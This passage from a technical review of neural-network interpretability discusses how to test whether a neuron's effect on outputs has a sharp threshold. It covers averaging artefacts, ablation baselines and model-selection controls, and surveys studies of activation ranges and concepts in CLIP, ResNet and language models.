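A logistic fit is unreliable if the sweep ends before the output levels off. A straight line looks much like the middle of a very tall, shallow logistic curve, so the data hardly constrain R and k. The fit also fails if no level of the sweep falls inside the rise, because every large k then fits equally well. For the dog neuron whose effect rises between 6 and 6.4, a sweep in steps of 0.5 can only show that the width is at most 0.25 (0.5 divided by the standard deviation of 2), which the researcher should report as an upper limit.

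### Averages can hide steps

All of these methods can miss sharp thresholds if the researcher first averages the effect over inputs whose thresholds differ. Suppose ten inputs each produce a step of the same size, the first at an activation of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. The average effect is then 10% of the full step at an activation of 1, 20% at 2, and 100% at 10. Measured at whole numbers, the average is a straight line, even though every input has a sharp threshold. Finer measurements would show ten small steps, but with a thousand inputs even those would be hard to see.

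Noise also makes a sharp threshold look gradual. *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise* models auditory nerve fibres as neurons that fire at either a resting rate or a maximum rate. With random noise in the input, the average response becomes a smooth S-shaped curve. If the switching points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average rises from 10% to 90% of the way between the two rates over about 2.6 units of input, however abrupt each switch is.

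Neuroscientists have argued about a similar case for years. When a monkey has to judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of some neurons in its parietal cortex ramps up or down before the monkey decides. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, suggested that each neuron's firing rate instead jumps once per trial, at a time that varies between trials. They fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to 40 neurons, and the stepping model scored better for 31 of them on a measure that accounts for model complexity. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

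*Cause for pause* (2016), a critical reply, points out that steps at different times and gradual drifts can produce the same average. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) added a baseline to the ramping model and let its output flatten at high values. This version accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. The stepping model's earlier advantage had depended partly on which ramping model it was compared with, just as the step in the worked example did better than a straight line but would have done worse than a hinge.

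Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 neurons at once in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, so they could follow single decisions without averaging over trials. The combined signal wandered gradually, as the drift account predicts. But this signal was a weighted sum over neurons, and Latimer and colleagues had already noted that neurons stepping at different times could add up to a ramp. A study of dopamine signals, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, classed about half of single trials as ramps and half as steps, so it had to rely on other evidence to argue for ramps.

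These are changes over time, so they aren't direct evidence of how an artificial neuron's activation affects the output. They do show how hard it is to detect a step when every measurement is noisy. Artificial networks with their random elements switched off give the same output every time for the same input and setting, so a researcher can plot the curve for each input separately and see whether it has a step.

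Another option is to line the curves up at their individual switching points before averaging, as Latimer and colleagues did. This can reveal a shape the curves share, but it can also create a misleading one, because lining up irregular curves at their largest jumps will make their average look like a step. Latimer and colleagues acknowledge that their aligned plots alone don't rule out ramping.

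### Values the neuron normally takes

An activation sweep can also produce a threshold by setting the neuron to values it never has. GELU never outputs less than about −0.17, so no input could bring a GELU neuron to −5. If the model's answers collapse at that value, the collapse is not evidence of how the model works on ordinary inputs. Even a value within the neuron's usual range can be unnatural for a particular input. The dog neuron reaches 8 on photographs of dogs, where many other neurons also respond to the dog. Setting it to 8 on a photograph of an empty lawn may give the later layers a combination of activations they never otherwise receive.

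The same problem arises in ablation, where the researcher has to decide what value counts as "off". In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared several choices in three language models (OPT, Mistral and RoBERTa) and a vision transformer (ViT). They replaced activations with zero, the unit's average, its most common value (which they call its peak), or activations recorded on random input, such as random characters or pixels. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after they replaced the activations of a randomly chosen half of the units.

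| Replacement value | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Average | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| From random input | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

In the vision transformer, the most common value, the average and zero did about equally well, with differences well within the margins of error. The most common value did slightly better in the language models, though in OPT it beat the average by about 2 points, only a little more than the margin of error. When the researchers replaced 90% of the units in RoBERTa, zero did best of the three and the most common value did worst. Random input usually did far more damage, but the test was harsh because random characters and pixels are nothing like the models' normal input.

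The three constants gave similar results because most units had activations spread symmetrically around zero, which made the constants nearly equal. Some units were exceptions, such as one in RoBERTa whose activation distribution had two peaks, neither at zero. The average for such a unit can fall between the peaks, at a value the unit rarely takes.

Pochinkov and colleagues propose that a unit has a default value when the input contains nothing it responds to. Ablating the unit would then do damage by removing information, and more damage if the replacement value is far from the default. If they are right, part of any decline at the far end of a sweep comes from the value's distance from the default. Their evidence is indirect because they changed at least a tenth of the units at once and never swept a single one. They also studied units inside the attention blocks, which have no activation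 function, and avoided MLP neurons because the activation function's bias toward positive values complicates the analysis. Their results therefore don't establish the right "off" value for an MLP neuron in a vision model.

### Controls

A formula with more bends always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty. One common choice is Akaike's information criterion. For n points, a total squared error E and p fitted parameters, it is

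AIC = n ln(E/n) + 2p

and the formula with the lowest value wins. As *SPOCK Tool for Constructing Empirical Volcano Diagrams from Catalytic Data* notes, each additional segment adds two parameters, in effect a position and a change of slope. In a sweep with 9 levels, an extra bend therefore has to reduce the squared error by 36% to be worth including. With 100 levels, 4% is enough.

A researcher can't strengthen the evidence just by adding levels. The criterion assumes that the points have independent errors, but neighbouring points in a sweep of one photograph lie on the same noiseless curve. With enough levels, almost any slight curvature will seem to justify a bend. Extra levels help measure how narrow a change is, but showing that the change is typical of the neuron requires more inputs.

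Some of those inputs should be held out when finding the threshold, so that they can be used to test it. Fong and colleagues fitted a hinge model to medical data on 236 mothers with HIV. The model suggested that an antibody measure was associated with a lower risk of passing on the virus only above 7.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 to 8.2. They repeatedly fitted the model to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61, against 0.50 for a model without the antibody measure. This shows that the antibody measure is informative, but it doesn't test the threshold, because the other model left the measure out. A test of the threshold would compare the hinge with a straight line or a smooth curve on the same held-out data.

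Researchers can also run the same analysis on neurons picked at random. If it finds thresholds in 30 of 100 random neurons, a threshold in the chosen neuron isn't unusual. The random neurons should have similar activation ranges and effects on the output, since the curve for a neuron with almost no effect is mostly rounding error. If a researcher searches a layer of 3,000 neurons and presents the 10 with the narrowest changes, some would look impressive in any layer, so the researcher has to choose the control neurons from many candidates in the same way.

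### A procedure

For an MLP neuron in an image classifier, a reasonable test would go as follows. The numbers are rough guides.

1. Record the neuron's pre-activation and activation on at least 10,000 ordinary images. Plot both, run the dip test on the pre-activations, and calculate the standard deviation s of the activations.
2. Choose 200 images that cover the neuron's whole range, and put half of them aside.
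3. On each of the other 100, sweep the neuron from the 1st to the 99th percentile of its activations in about 50 steps. Record the logit, because the predicted label can flip even when the logit changes steadily.
4. Plot each image's curve separately. Wherever one rises or falls steeply, repeat that part of the sweep with steps ten times smaller.
5. Fit a straight line, a hinge, a segmented line, a step and a logistic curve to each image's results, and compare them with a penalty for extra parameters.
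6. For each curve that levels off at both ends, calculate the distance between 10% and 90% of the change and divide it by s. Decide in advance what counts as narrow, for example a width below 0.25.
7. Repeat the sweeps and fits on the images put aside, with the same definition of narrow. Check whether the thresholds are as common as before, and whether they fall at similar activations.
8. Do the same for 100 random neurons from the same layer, matched for activation range and size of effect.
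9. Compare the swept output at each activation with the output on images that naturally produce that activation. If the change appears only in the sweep, the intervention may have caused it.
10. Report the share of images with a narrow change, the spread of its location, the range of the sweep and the results for the random neurons.

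## Different concepts at different activation levels

If a neuron's highest activations all come from skiing photographs, researchers usually label it "skiing", even though weaker activations are far more common and the images that cause them may show something else. Several studies have therefore looked at the whole activation range. They find that a neuron often responds to different concepts at different activation levels, but the change from one concept to another isn't necessarily abrupt.

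### A person neuron and a region neuron in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. They divided a neuron's values, including negative pre-activations, into evenly spaced ranges and sampled the same number of images from each. They had to search millions of images to fill the most extreme ranges. A person who couldn't see the activations then sorted the images into categories.

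"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. In a sample of about 650 labelled images, more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to him. Activations that high would be almost impossible in a bell curve, but this neuron's activations have much thicker tails. At lower levels, the neuron also responds to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. A second test used photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the median activation for each person. The paper describes the result as a landscape of associations in which Trump is the tallest peak, which sounds more like a gradual change than a sharp threshold.

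The second test also catches cases that the first can miss. Suppose a neuron exceeds 30 standard deviations on 100 images, all of Trump, and stays close to zero on 10 million, of which 1,000 show him. Images of Trump would make up all of the top range and 0.01% of the bottom range, so a labelled sample from the bottom range would probably include none of them, even though that range contains ten times as many. Goh and colleagues point out that plots of this kind show a neuron's precision but not how many examples of a concept it misses.

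Another neuron responds to East Africa. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national associations, while its medium activations were mostly related to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Goh and colleagues call this a "distinct regime change" and say it was the first they had seen in a neuron they studied closely. Their description is probably the closest thing to a direct report of a sharp threshold in an ordinary vision neuron.

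They don't estimate the width of the change, though, and the design limits how narrow a change it could detect. With evenly spaced ranges, a boundary can't be located more precisely than the width of one range, and they labelled only a little over 400 images for this neuron. With 20 images in a range, for example, a measured share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Their explanation doesn't require an abrupt change either. They suggest that any picture of people gives weak evidence about the region, whereas a flag is rare but gives strong evidence.

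### Explaining each range separately

Hand-labelling is too slow for thousands of neurons, so others have automated it. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by matching a neuron with a logical formula, such as "street OR car park", instead of a single concept. Like Network Dissection, it used only the highest activations.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for concepts across each neuron's whole range of non-zero activations. They studied the last layer of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, using ADE20K, a set of images with labelled objects and regions. For each neuron, they pooled the non-zero values from every position in its activation map and split them into five ranges with K-means, which groups values around a chosen number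 of centres. They then searched for the three-concept formula that best overlapped with the positions in each range.

The table uses the overlap score from Network Dissection. The third column gives the share of positions in the range that fell on the labelled concept.

| Activation range | Overlap score | Positions on the labelled concept | Neurons with no specific concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
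| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The lowest range has the best score but the least informative labels, which are typically unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found that the method produces the same kind of label for untrained networks, so they treat such a range as unspecialised. The last column counts these cases in a sample of 128 neurons. The higher ranges have more specific labels, but even in the top one, less than a quarter of the positions fall on the labelled concept.

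In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, where values can be negative, the middle range, nearest zero, was unspecialised for 95% of neurons, while the lowest and highest ranges were each unspecialised for only 5%. Strongly negative values can therefore also correspond to particular concepts, as Goh and colleagues found in CLIP.

La Rosa and colleagues call the general pattern in ReLU layers progressive specialisation, in which lower activations match broad concepts like buildings or sky and higher ones match more complex objects. Neuron 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, while neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Some of this may be a single detection fading out at its edges, because the method treats each position in the activation map separately. The researchers observed that lower activations tend to surround the object that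 the highest ones mark. If a neuron detects a tower and its map fades into the surrounding sky, the low range will be labelled "sky" even though the neuron doesn't detect sky.

La Rosa and colleagues also judged by hand whether each neuron's concepts were related, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. Across all five ranges, about 85% of neurons were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found in the highest range alone. Examining more ranges would raise the figure by itself. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of neurons would have at least one such range. The close match is partly luck, because the ranges aren't really independent and La Rosa and colleagues also counted cases where concepts in different ranges were unrelated to each other. Still, the jump from 31% to 85% is little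 evidence of how neurons behave at weak activations.

The boundaries between the ranges are not thresholds either. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, K-means will cut them at 2, 4, 6 and 8, whatever is in the images. The labels can also change abruptly while the scores change gradually, because the method keeps only the best formula for each range. Suppose the score for "street" falls across the five ranges from 0.13 to 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, while the score for "car park" rises from 0.08 to 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The label switches from street to car park between the third and fourth ranges, even though each score changes by only 0.01 from one range to the next. To find a threshold, researchers would have to track both scores across much narrower ranges.

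### How much of the effect comes from the top

The content of weak activations matters mainly if they influence a network's answers. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this influence on ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss (a measure of error) changed for every image in a standard ImageNet test set. They averaged the two changes to get the neuron's impact on that image. They then calculated what share of the neuron's total impact came from the images with the highest activations, counting the size of each impact regardless of whether it was good or bad.

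| Images with the highest activations | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share if the effect is proportional to activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 33.0% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% | 84.7% |

The top 0.2% is 100 images, as many as some popular labelling methods use. Together, these images have almost eight times their proportional share of the impact, but they still account for only 1.5% of it.

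The last column isn't from the study. It shows what one would expect if each neuron's impact were simply proportional to its activation and its activations followed an exponential distribution, in which each further unit of activation makes a value rarer by the same factor. Goh and colleagues say that the tails in CLIP tend to look like this. The top fraction β of images then has a share of

β(1 − ln β)

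of the total impact. The measured shares are close to this, particularly for the top 0.2% to 10% across all layers. So the results don't need thresholds to explain them. They don't rule thresholds out either, because they come from ablations and are averages over many neurons.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* seems to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's result. It found that each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images. The conflict may come partly from what each study measured. The CLIP study counted the images on which a neuron had a significant effect, and it included only the effect that flows through later attention heads to the output. Oikarinen and Weng added up every effect, however small. A neuron can have a significant effect on only a few images and still have most of its total effect on the other images. The two studies also used different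 models, so the remaining disagreement could be real.

### Bands in language models

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit claim that concepts have their own activation ranges. It studied language models, namely Llama-3.2-3B and fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on five labelled datasets. Two contain film reviews (IMDB and SST2), one contains text labelled by emotion, one contains news in four topics (AG News), and one contains encyclopedia articles in 14 categories (DBpedia). The paper uses "neurons" to mean channels of the residual stream near the end of the model, so the results may not carry over to MLP neurons, let alone to vision models.

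Each channel's activations, plotted separately for each concept, such as sports news or business news, looked like bell curves. In Llama, the average skewness was close to 0 and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 0 and 3 for a true bell curve. Channels skewed to the left and right can cancel out in an average, but another check measured how far each individual distribution's cumulative curve was from that of a bell curve. On every dataset, at least 91% of channels stayed within 10 percentage points.

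The curves for different concepts can each be bell-shaped and still overlap. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal in their abstract, but their own figures show much more. The table gives the share of comparisons between two concepts in which the overlap was below 25%, then the share in which it was above 75%.

| Model | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52% / 13% | 56% / 12% | 86% / 4% |
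| GPT-2 | 23% / 24% | 22% / 26% | 67% / 9% |
| Llama | 18% / 28% | 4% / 42% | 27% / 24% |

In Llama, high overlap was more common than low overlap for two of the three datasets. BERT and GPT-2 had extra training to tell these categories apart, while Llama only got a few examples in its prompt. That training probably pushed the curves apart, in which case the separate bands are partly a product of the task.

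The researchers also compared texts from different parts of a band. For a channel in Llama associated with science and technology, texts near the average were about microchips, while those near the top mixed technology with business. Gemini Pro, a language model, identified these themes, but it had been told the category and the position of each text in the band, so the labelling was not blind, unlike that of CLIP's neurons.

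Their intervention, NeuronLens, gives each concept the band

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's activations for that concept. To erase a concept, NeuronLens sets a channel to zero only when its activation falls inside the band. They compared this with setting the same channels to zero every time. In both cases they chose the channels with the highest average activations for the concept, ignoring sign (50% of channels in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

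| Model and data | Target concept, whole channel | Target concept, band only | Other concepts, whole channel | Other concepts, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

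The band-only version erased the target almost as well and did less damage to the other concepts and to Llama's general ability to predict text. Erasing AG News topics raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia from 7.0 to 8.0 with bands and to 12.8 with whole channels. GPT-2 on AG News was an exception, because its confidence in the other topics fell further with bands (22 points against 16), even though its accuracy held up better.

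This is useful for removing a concept, but it is weaker evidence about what the bands mean. The band-only version zeroes only some of the activations that the whole-channel version zeroes, so one would expect it to do less damage even if the bands had no special meaning. A good control would zero the same number of activations in a band of the same width placed elsewhere. Llama's bands also seem to overlap heavily, since the other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points when one was erased by its band. If another concept has the same spread, the band contains 93% of its activations when its mean is σ away and 7% when its mean is 4σ away.

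### A score for separation

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, turned the distance between such curves into a score. With fᵢ for the distribution of activations for concept i, M for an equal mixture of the k distributions, and H for entropy (a measure of how uncertain a value is), it is

score = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

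A score of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues used five labelled text datasets to compare the channels of the language model Gemma-2-2B with the units of sparse autoencoders trained on those channels. The channels scored between 0.31 and 0.41. An autoencoder with about 16,000 units scored between 0.43 and 0.65, and one with about 65,000 scored between 0.45 and 0.71, so both autoencoders separated concepts better than the channels did on every dataset.

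Some of the improvement may come from the convention of automatically giving a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. Sparse autoencoders probably make such cases more common, because they keep most of their units off for any given input.

For two concepts with bell curves of equal spread σ, the score is about 0.40 when the means are σ apart and 0.70 when they are 2σ apart. This is only a rough guide because the datasets had 4 to 14 concepts, but it suggests that a typical channel doesn't separate concepts cleanly and that even the better autoencoder units leave a lot of overlap.

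### When does a band have a sharp edge?

Suppose a researcher knows the distribution of activations for each concept and wants to know which concept a particular activation a came from. If all the concepts are equally common, the probability that it came from concept i is

P(i | a) = fᵢ(a) / [f₁(a) + f₂(a) + … + fₖ(a)]

Fereidouni and colleagues use this formula to decide how strongly to suppress an activation when erasing a concept. It can also show how abruptly one concept replaces another as the activation rises.

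Take two concepts, A and B, with bell curves of equal spread σ. Their means are μ and μ + d, and m is the point halfway between them. The logarithm of the odds in favour of B is

ln[f_B(a) / f_A(a)] = [(a − μ)² − (a − μ − d)²] / 2σ² = (d/σ²)(a − m)

The squared terms in a cancel, so the log-odds are a straight line. The probability of B is therefore a logistic curve with its midpoint at m and a steepness of d/σ². As before, going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 divided by the steepness, or more exactly

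a₉₀ − a₁₀ = 2 ln 9 · σ²/d ≈ 4.39σ²/d

If the means are σ apart, the change from A to B takes 4.4σ. If they are 4σ apart, it takes 1.1σ.

To compare this with the width defined at the beginning, we divide it by s, the standard deviation of all the neuron's activations. If the inputs contain only A and B in equal numbers, s² = σ² + d²/4. The last column of the table gives the share of inputs whose activations fall between the 10% and 90% points.

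| Distance between means | a₉₀ − a₁₀ | Width (divided by s) | Inputs in the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 4.4σ | 3.9 | 95% |
| 2σ | 2.2σ | 1.6 | 52% |
| 4σ | 1.1σ | 0.49 | 7% |
| 6σ | 0.73σ | 0.23 | 0.4% |

When the means are σ apart, almost every input falls in the transition, so there is no meaningful boundary. At 4σ, a cutoff at m classifies about 98% of inputs correctly, but the transition still spans half a standard deviation of the neuron's activation. The means have to be about 5.8σ apart to get the width below 0.25 standard deviations, the detection procedure's example of a narrow change. Sharp edges are therefore much harder to find than statistically different bands, which are easy to find. A test that finds two groups in the activations, such as a mixture model, can't show that the edge between them is sharp without an estimate of d/σ.

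If one concept is more common than the other, the boundary moves towards the rarer one, but the width in units of σ stays the same. If A is 100 times as common as B, the boundary moves towards B by σ² ln(100)/d, or 1.15σ if the means are 4σ apart. Flags are presumably much rarer than people in CLIP's images, so the activation at which the East Africa neuron's images change from people to flags depends partly on how many flags the collection contains. If the spreads differ, the log-odds are no longer a straight line, and the concept with the wider spread is more likely at both extremes, so a single threshold can't describe that case.

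Assuming a bell curve also favours a sharp transition. If the activations for two concepts follow exponential distributions with means of 2 and 4, the log-odds rise by only 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per unit of activation. The transition then takes 4.39/0.25 = 17.6 units, more than four times the larger mean. Neurons with tails like those in CLIP could therefore have very gradual boundaries even if their average activations for two concepts differ a lot.

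Some researchers have dropped hard boundaries. *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, to describe how neurons relate to concepts and how several neurons contribute to a concept together. Adjusting activations according to these sets improved a model's answers to questions about images. Fuzzy sets can easily describe a gradual boundary, but using them assumes that membership is graded and doesn't test whether it is.

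### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng offer a simpler account, in which a neuron doesn't have separate bands at all. They describe its activation as a weighted sum

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. They get these probabilities either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They then fit the weights to activations from the neuron's whole range, with at most ten concepts per neuron.

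Neuron 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, for example, activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and more weakly for dogs and similar animals. Methods that examine only the highest activations miss the dogs. In the linear description, snowmobile has a weight of 2.78, ski 2.60 and sled 1.97. If dogs have a smaller positive weight, say 1, a picture of a dog will produce an activation of about 1 and a picture of a snowmobile about 2.8. Sorting the images by activation then gives a dog band and a snow band, although the neuron computes the same weighted sum for every image.

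The East Africa neuron could work the same way. If a face adds 1 to the activation and a flag adds 4, medium activations will come mostly from people and high ones from flags. If everything else in the image varies the activation with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two means are 3 apart, or 6σ, and the boundary is sharp, with a width of about 0.23. A weighted sum can therefore produce a sharp change in concepts between activation ranges.

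Oikarinen and Weng argue that their description is as complete as the five-range one and much easier to understand, since five formulas of three concepts each contain 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways. A simpler description isn't necessarily more accurate, however. They tested theirs by using it to predict activations on new images. For ResNet-50, the predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.38 on average when the concepts came from SigLIP, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method they tested. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. They also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. Their method scored 0.07 on a scale where always using the neuron's average activation scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

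With ten concepts or fewer, the weighted sum leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. The unexplained part could come from concepts missing from the list, errors in SigLIP's probabilities, or real departures from a sum, so it isn't evidence for bands. Distinguishing these causes requires different data.

Photographs that contain both concepts would help test whether a neuron adds its responses to them. For a neuron with weights of 1 for dogs and 2.8 for snowmobiles, the weighted sum predicts an activation of about 3.8 when both are present. If the activation stays near 2.8, the neuron is closer to picking the stronger concept. The comparison should use pre-activations, so that ReLU doesn't hide part of the sum, and it should include many natural photographs, since a dog pasted into a snow scene may be unusual input for the network.

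One could also fit two models to the same neuron, a plain weighted sum of concepts and a model that lets concepts interact, and compare their predictions on held-out images. If the second is clearly better with the same list of concepts, the neuron isn't just adding them. Both tests examine only how the neuron responds to its inputs. Even if it simply adds up concepts, later layers could treat its low and high activations differently.

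Checking that requires setting the activation directly. If later layers use the dog band and the snow band as separate signals, raising neuron 136's activation from zero should first increase the scores for dog breeds, then lower them as the activation enters the snow band and the snowmobile score starts to rise. If later layers use the activation as a single quantity, each score should move in one direction throughout.

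## How outputs change as one neuron's activation is raised

To find a threshold in the output response, researchers have to set a neuron's activation themselves and record the model's output. They have mostly done this in language models, where two studies seem to disagree. One found that the output changes almost in proportion to a neuron's activation, and the other found response curves that bend in different ways.

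### Straight lines for typical neurons

The evidence that outputs change linearly with a neuron's activation comes from *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, which covers MLP neurons in seven models: two sizes of BERT, four Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt asked for a fact with a one-token answer, such as the capital of Japan. The researchers tracked the probability of the right answer as they shifted the activation of one random neuron at a time by up to 10 in either direction, a range that covers most of the activations these models normally produce.

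For each neuron and prompt, they calculated r, the absolute correlation between the shift and the change in probability. The average r was high in every model even over the full range of shifts, and higher over narrower ranges. They called a neuron linear if r was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. Between 92% and 97% of neurons qualified in six of the models, but only 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B.

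This criterion excludes some thresholds but not others. If the output is flat, jumps once and is flat again, r can't exceed 0.87, so a neuron with a clean step inside the window would have failed. An output that stays flat for the first quarter of the window and then rises in a straight line would have passed, with an r of 0.98. So would a straight line with a jump in the middle that makes up a fifth of the total change, with an r of 0.99. The neurons that failed in Qwen could have bends, steps, or effects so small that rounding errors distort the curve, and the correlation alone isn't enough to determine which.

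The window also starts from whatever activation the prompt produces. If a neuron is usually near 0 and has a threshold at 5, a shift of 2 won't reach the threshold. The wider sweeps would, but the effect of a few such neurons could easily go unnoticed in an average over 1,000.

The researchers suggest that the lines are straight because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. They note in support that r falls as the shifts get larger, and that it is higher in larger models, where each neuron matters less. They also added up the slopes of individual neurons to predict the effect of shifting many neurons at once. The predictions got worse as they included more neurons, but the correlation with the actual changes was still at least 0.7 for 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5.

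If they're right, the result largely reflects how weak a typical neuron is. A random neuron in a large model hardly affects the answer, so it can't push many later neurons past the points where they switch on.

The signs of the measured slopes don't fit this explanation. A slope measured over small shifts should match the gradient that standard software calculates. The sizes did match, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the signs often differed, and the researchers had to reverse the gradient's sign for neurons with negative activations. A plain shift shouldn't need that correction, so there may be a quirk in how they applied or recorded the shifts. Such a quirk would reverse a line's slope but wouldn't make a curved line straight.

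### Curves for strong units

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* reports nonlinear responses in Llama 3.2 3B on the task of translating single English words into French, such as "loved" into "aimé". The units studied were individual dimensions of the attention heads' outputs, of which this model has 28 × 24 × 128 = 86,016. The researchers changed a few of the top 16 units for the task, one at a time, and plotted the logit of the correct French token, averaged over 100 prompts, which gave curves that differed from unit to unit.

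The study describes the response curves as nonlinear, which is evidence that they bend but not that any of them is sharp. Averaging over prompts also limits what the curves can show. A steep rise in the average would be good evidence for a threshold that most prompts share, but a gentle rise could still come from sharp steps that occur at different activations for different prompts.

The study traces such nonlinear effects to activation functions and to products, which occur when attention multiplies one activation by another. It illustrates products with a toy network that makes two copies of its input x and multiplies them, so the output is x². If x is 3, adding 1 to the input raises the output from 9 to 16, a change of 7. Adding 1 to only one of the copies raises the output by 3. Making both changes raises it by 11, one more than the sum of their separate effects.

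The same toy network shows how much a product can bend the response to a single unit. Adding δ to the input changes the output by

2xδ + δ²

which is part of a parabola. If x starts at 0 and δ goes from 0 to 10, the output completes 10% of its change at 3.2 and 90% at 9.5. That is 63% of the sweep, compared with 80% for a straight line, so one product on its own is a long way from a threshold.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

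| | *Neuron Empirical Gradient* | *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | MLP neuron | One dimension of an attention head's output |
| Selection | Random | From the top 16 for the task |
| Output | Probability of the correct token | Logit of the correct token |
| Averaging | One correlation per neuron and prompt, then an average | One curve per unit, averaged over 100 prompts |

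The type of unit probably matters least, because both types add a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and later layers process a given change the same way whatever its source. How the units were selected probably matters most, because a strong unit can change later neurons' activations much more than a random one can. The ranges may also differ. One version of the French experiment's steering method scales the changes by factors of up to 50.

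Measuring probability instead of the logit would also make the curves for weak neurons look straighter than those for strong ones. Suppose the correct answer starts at a probability of 50%. If a neuron raises the answer's logit by 0.01 per unit of activation, shifting the activation by −10 to +10 moves the probability from 47.5% to 52.5% in an almost straight line. If it raises the logit by 1 per unit, the probability goes from almost 0 to almost 100% along an S-shaped curve, even though the logit rises in a straight line. This effect can't explain the curves for the French task, which show logits.

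The results don't contradict each other, because random neurons can have nearly straight response curves over short ranges while a few strong units have curved ones. Sweeping the activations of both groups in the same model, and plotting a separate curve for each prompt, would show whether strength alone accounts for the difference.

The French study also suggests that slopes don't fully capture how units affect outputs. The researchers changed 64 units at once to make the models perform a task without examples. When they chose the units by slope and scaled all the changes together, average accuracy was between 53% and 74%, depending on the model and type of task. When they repeatedly revised both the choice of units and the strength of each change, it rose to between 86% and 98%. The gap could come from interactions between units, bends in the responses of single units, or simply the freedom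 to give each unit its own strength.

### Effects that appear only within a band

A forum post about Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, describes a neuron that seems to have a clear role only over a narrow range of activations. Its author calls the work exploratory and spent about 20 hours on the project. The author gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and added different amounts to the activation of neuron 3428 in layer 18 at the last token. For each amount, the author recorded the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "the".

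Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the neuron's activation raised Austin's lead by about 0.1 to 0.15. Larger additions, large subtractions and setting the neuron to zero reduced the lead sharply. The author concludes that, inside the band, the neuron favours a specific name over a generic word.

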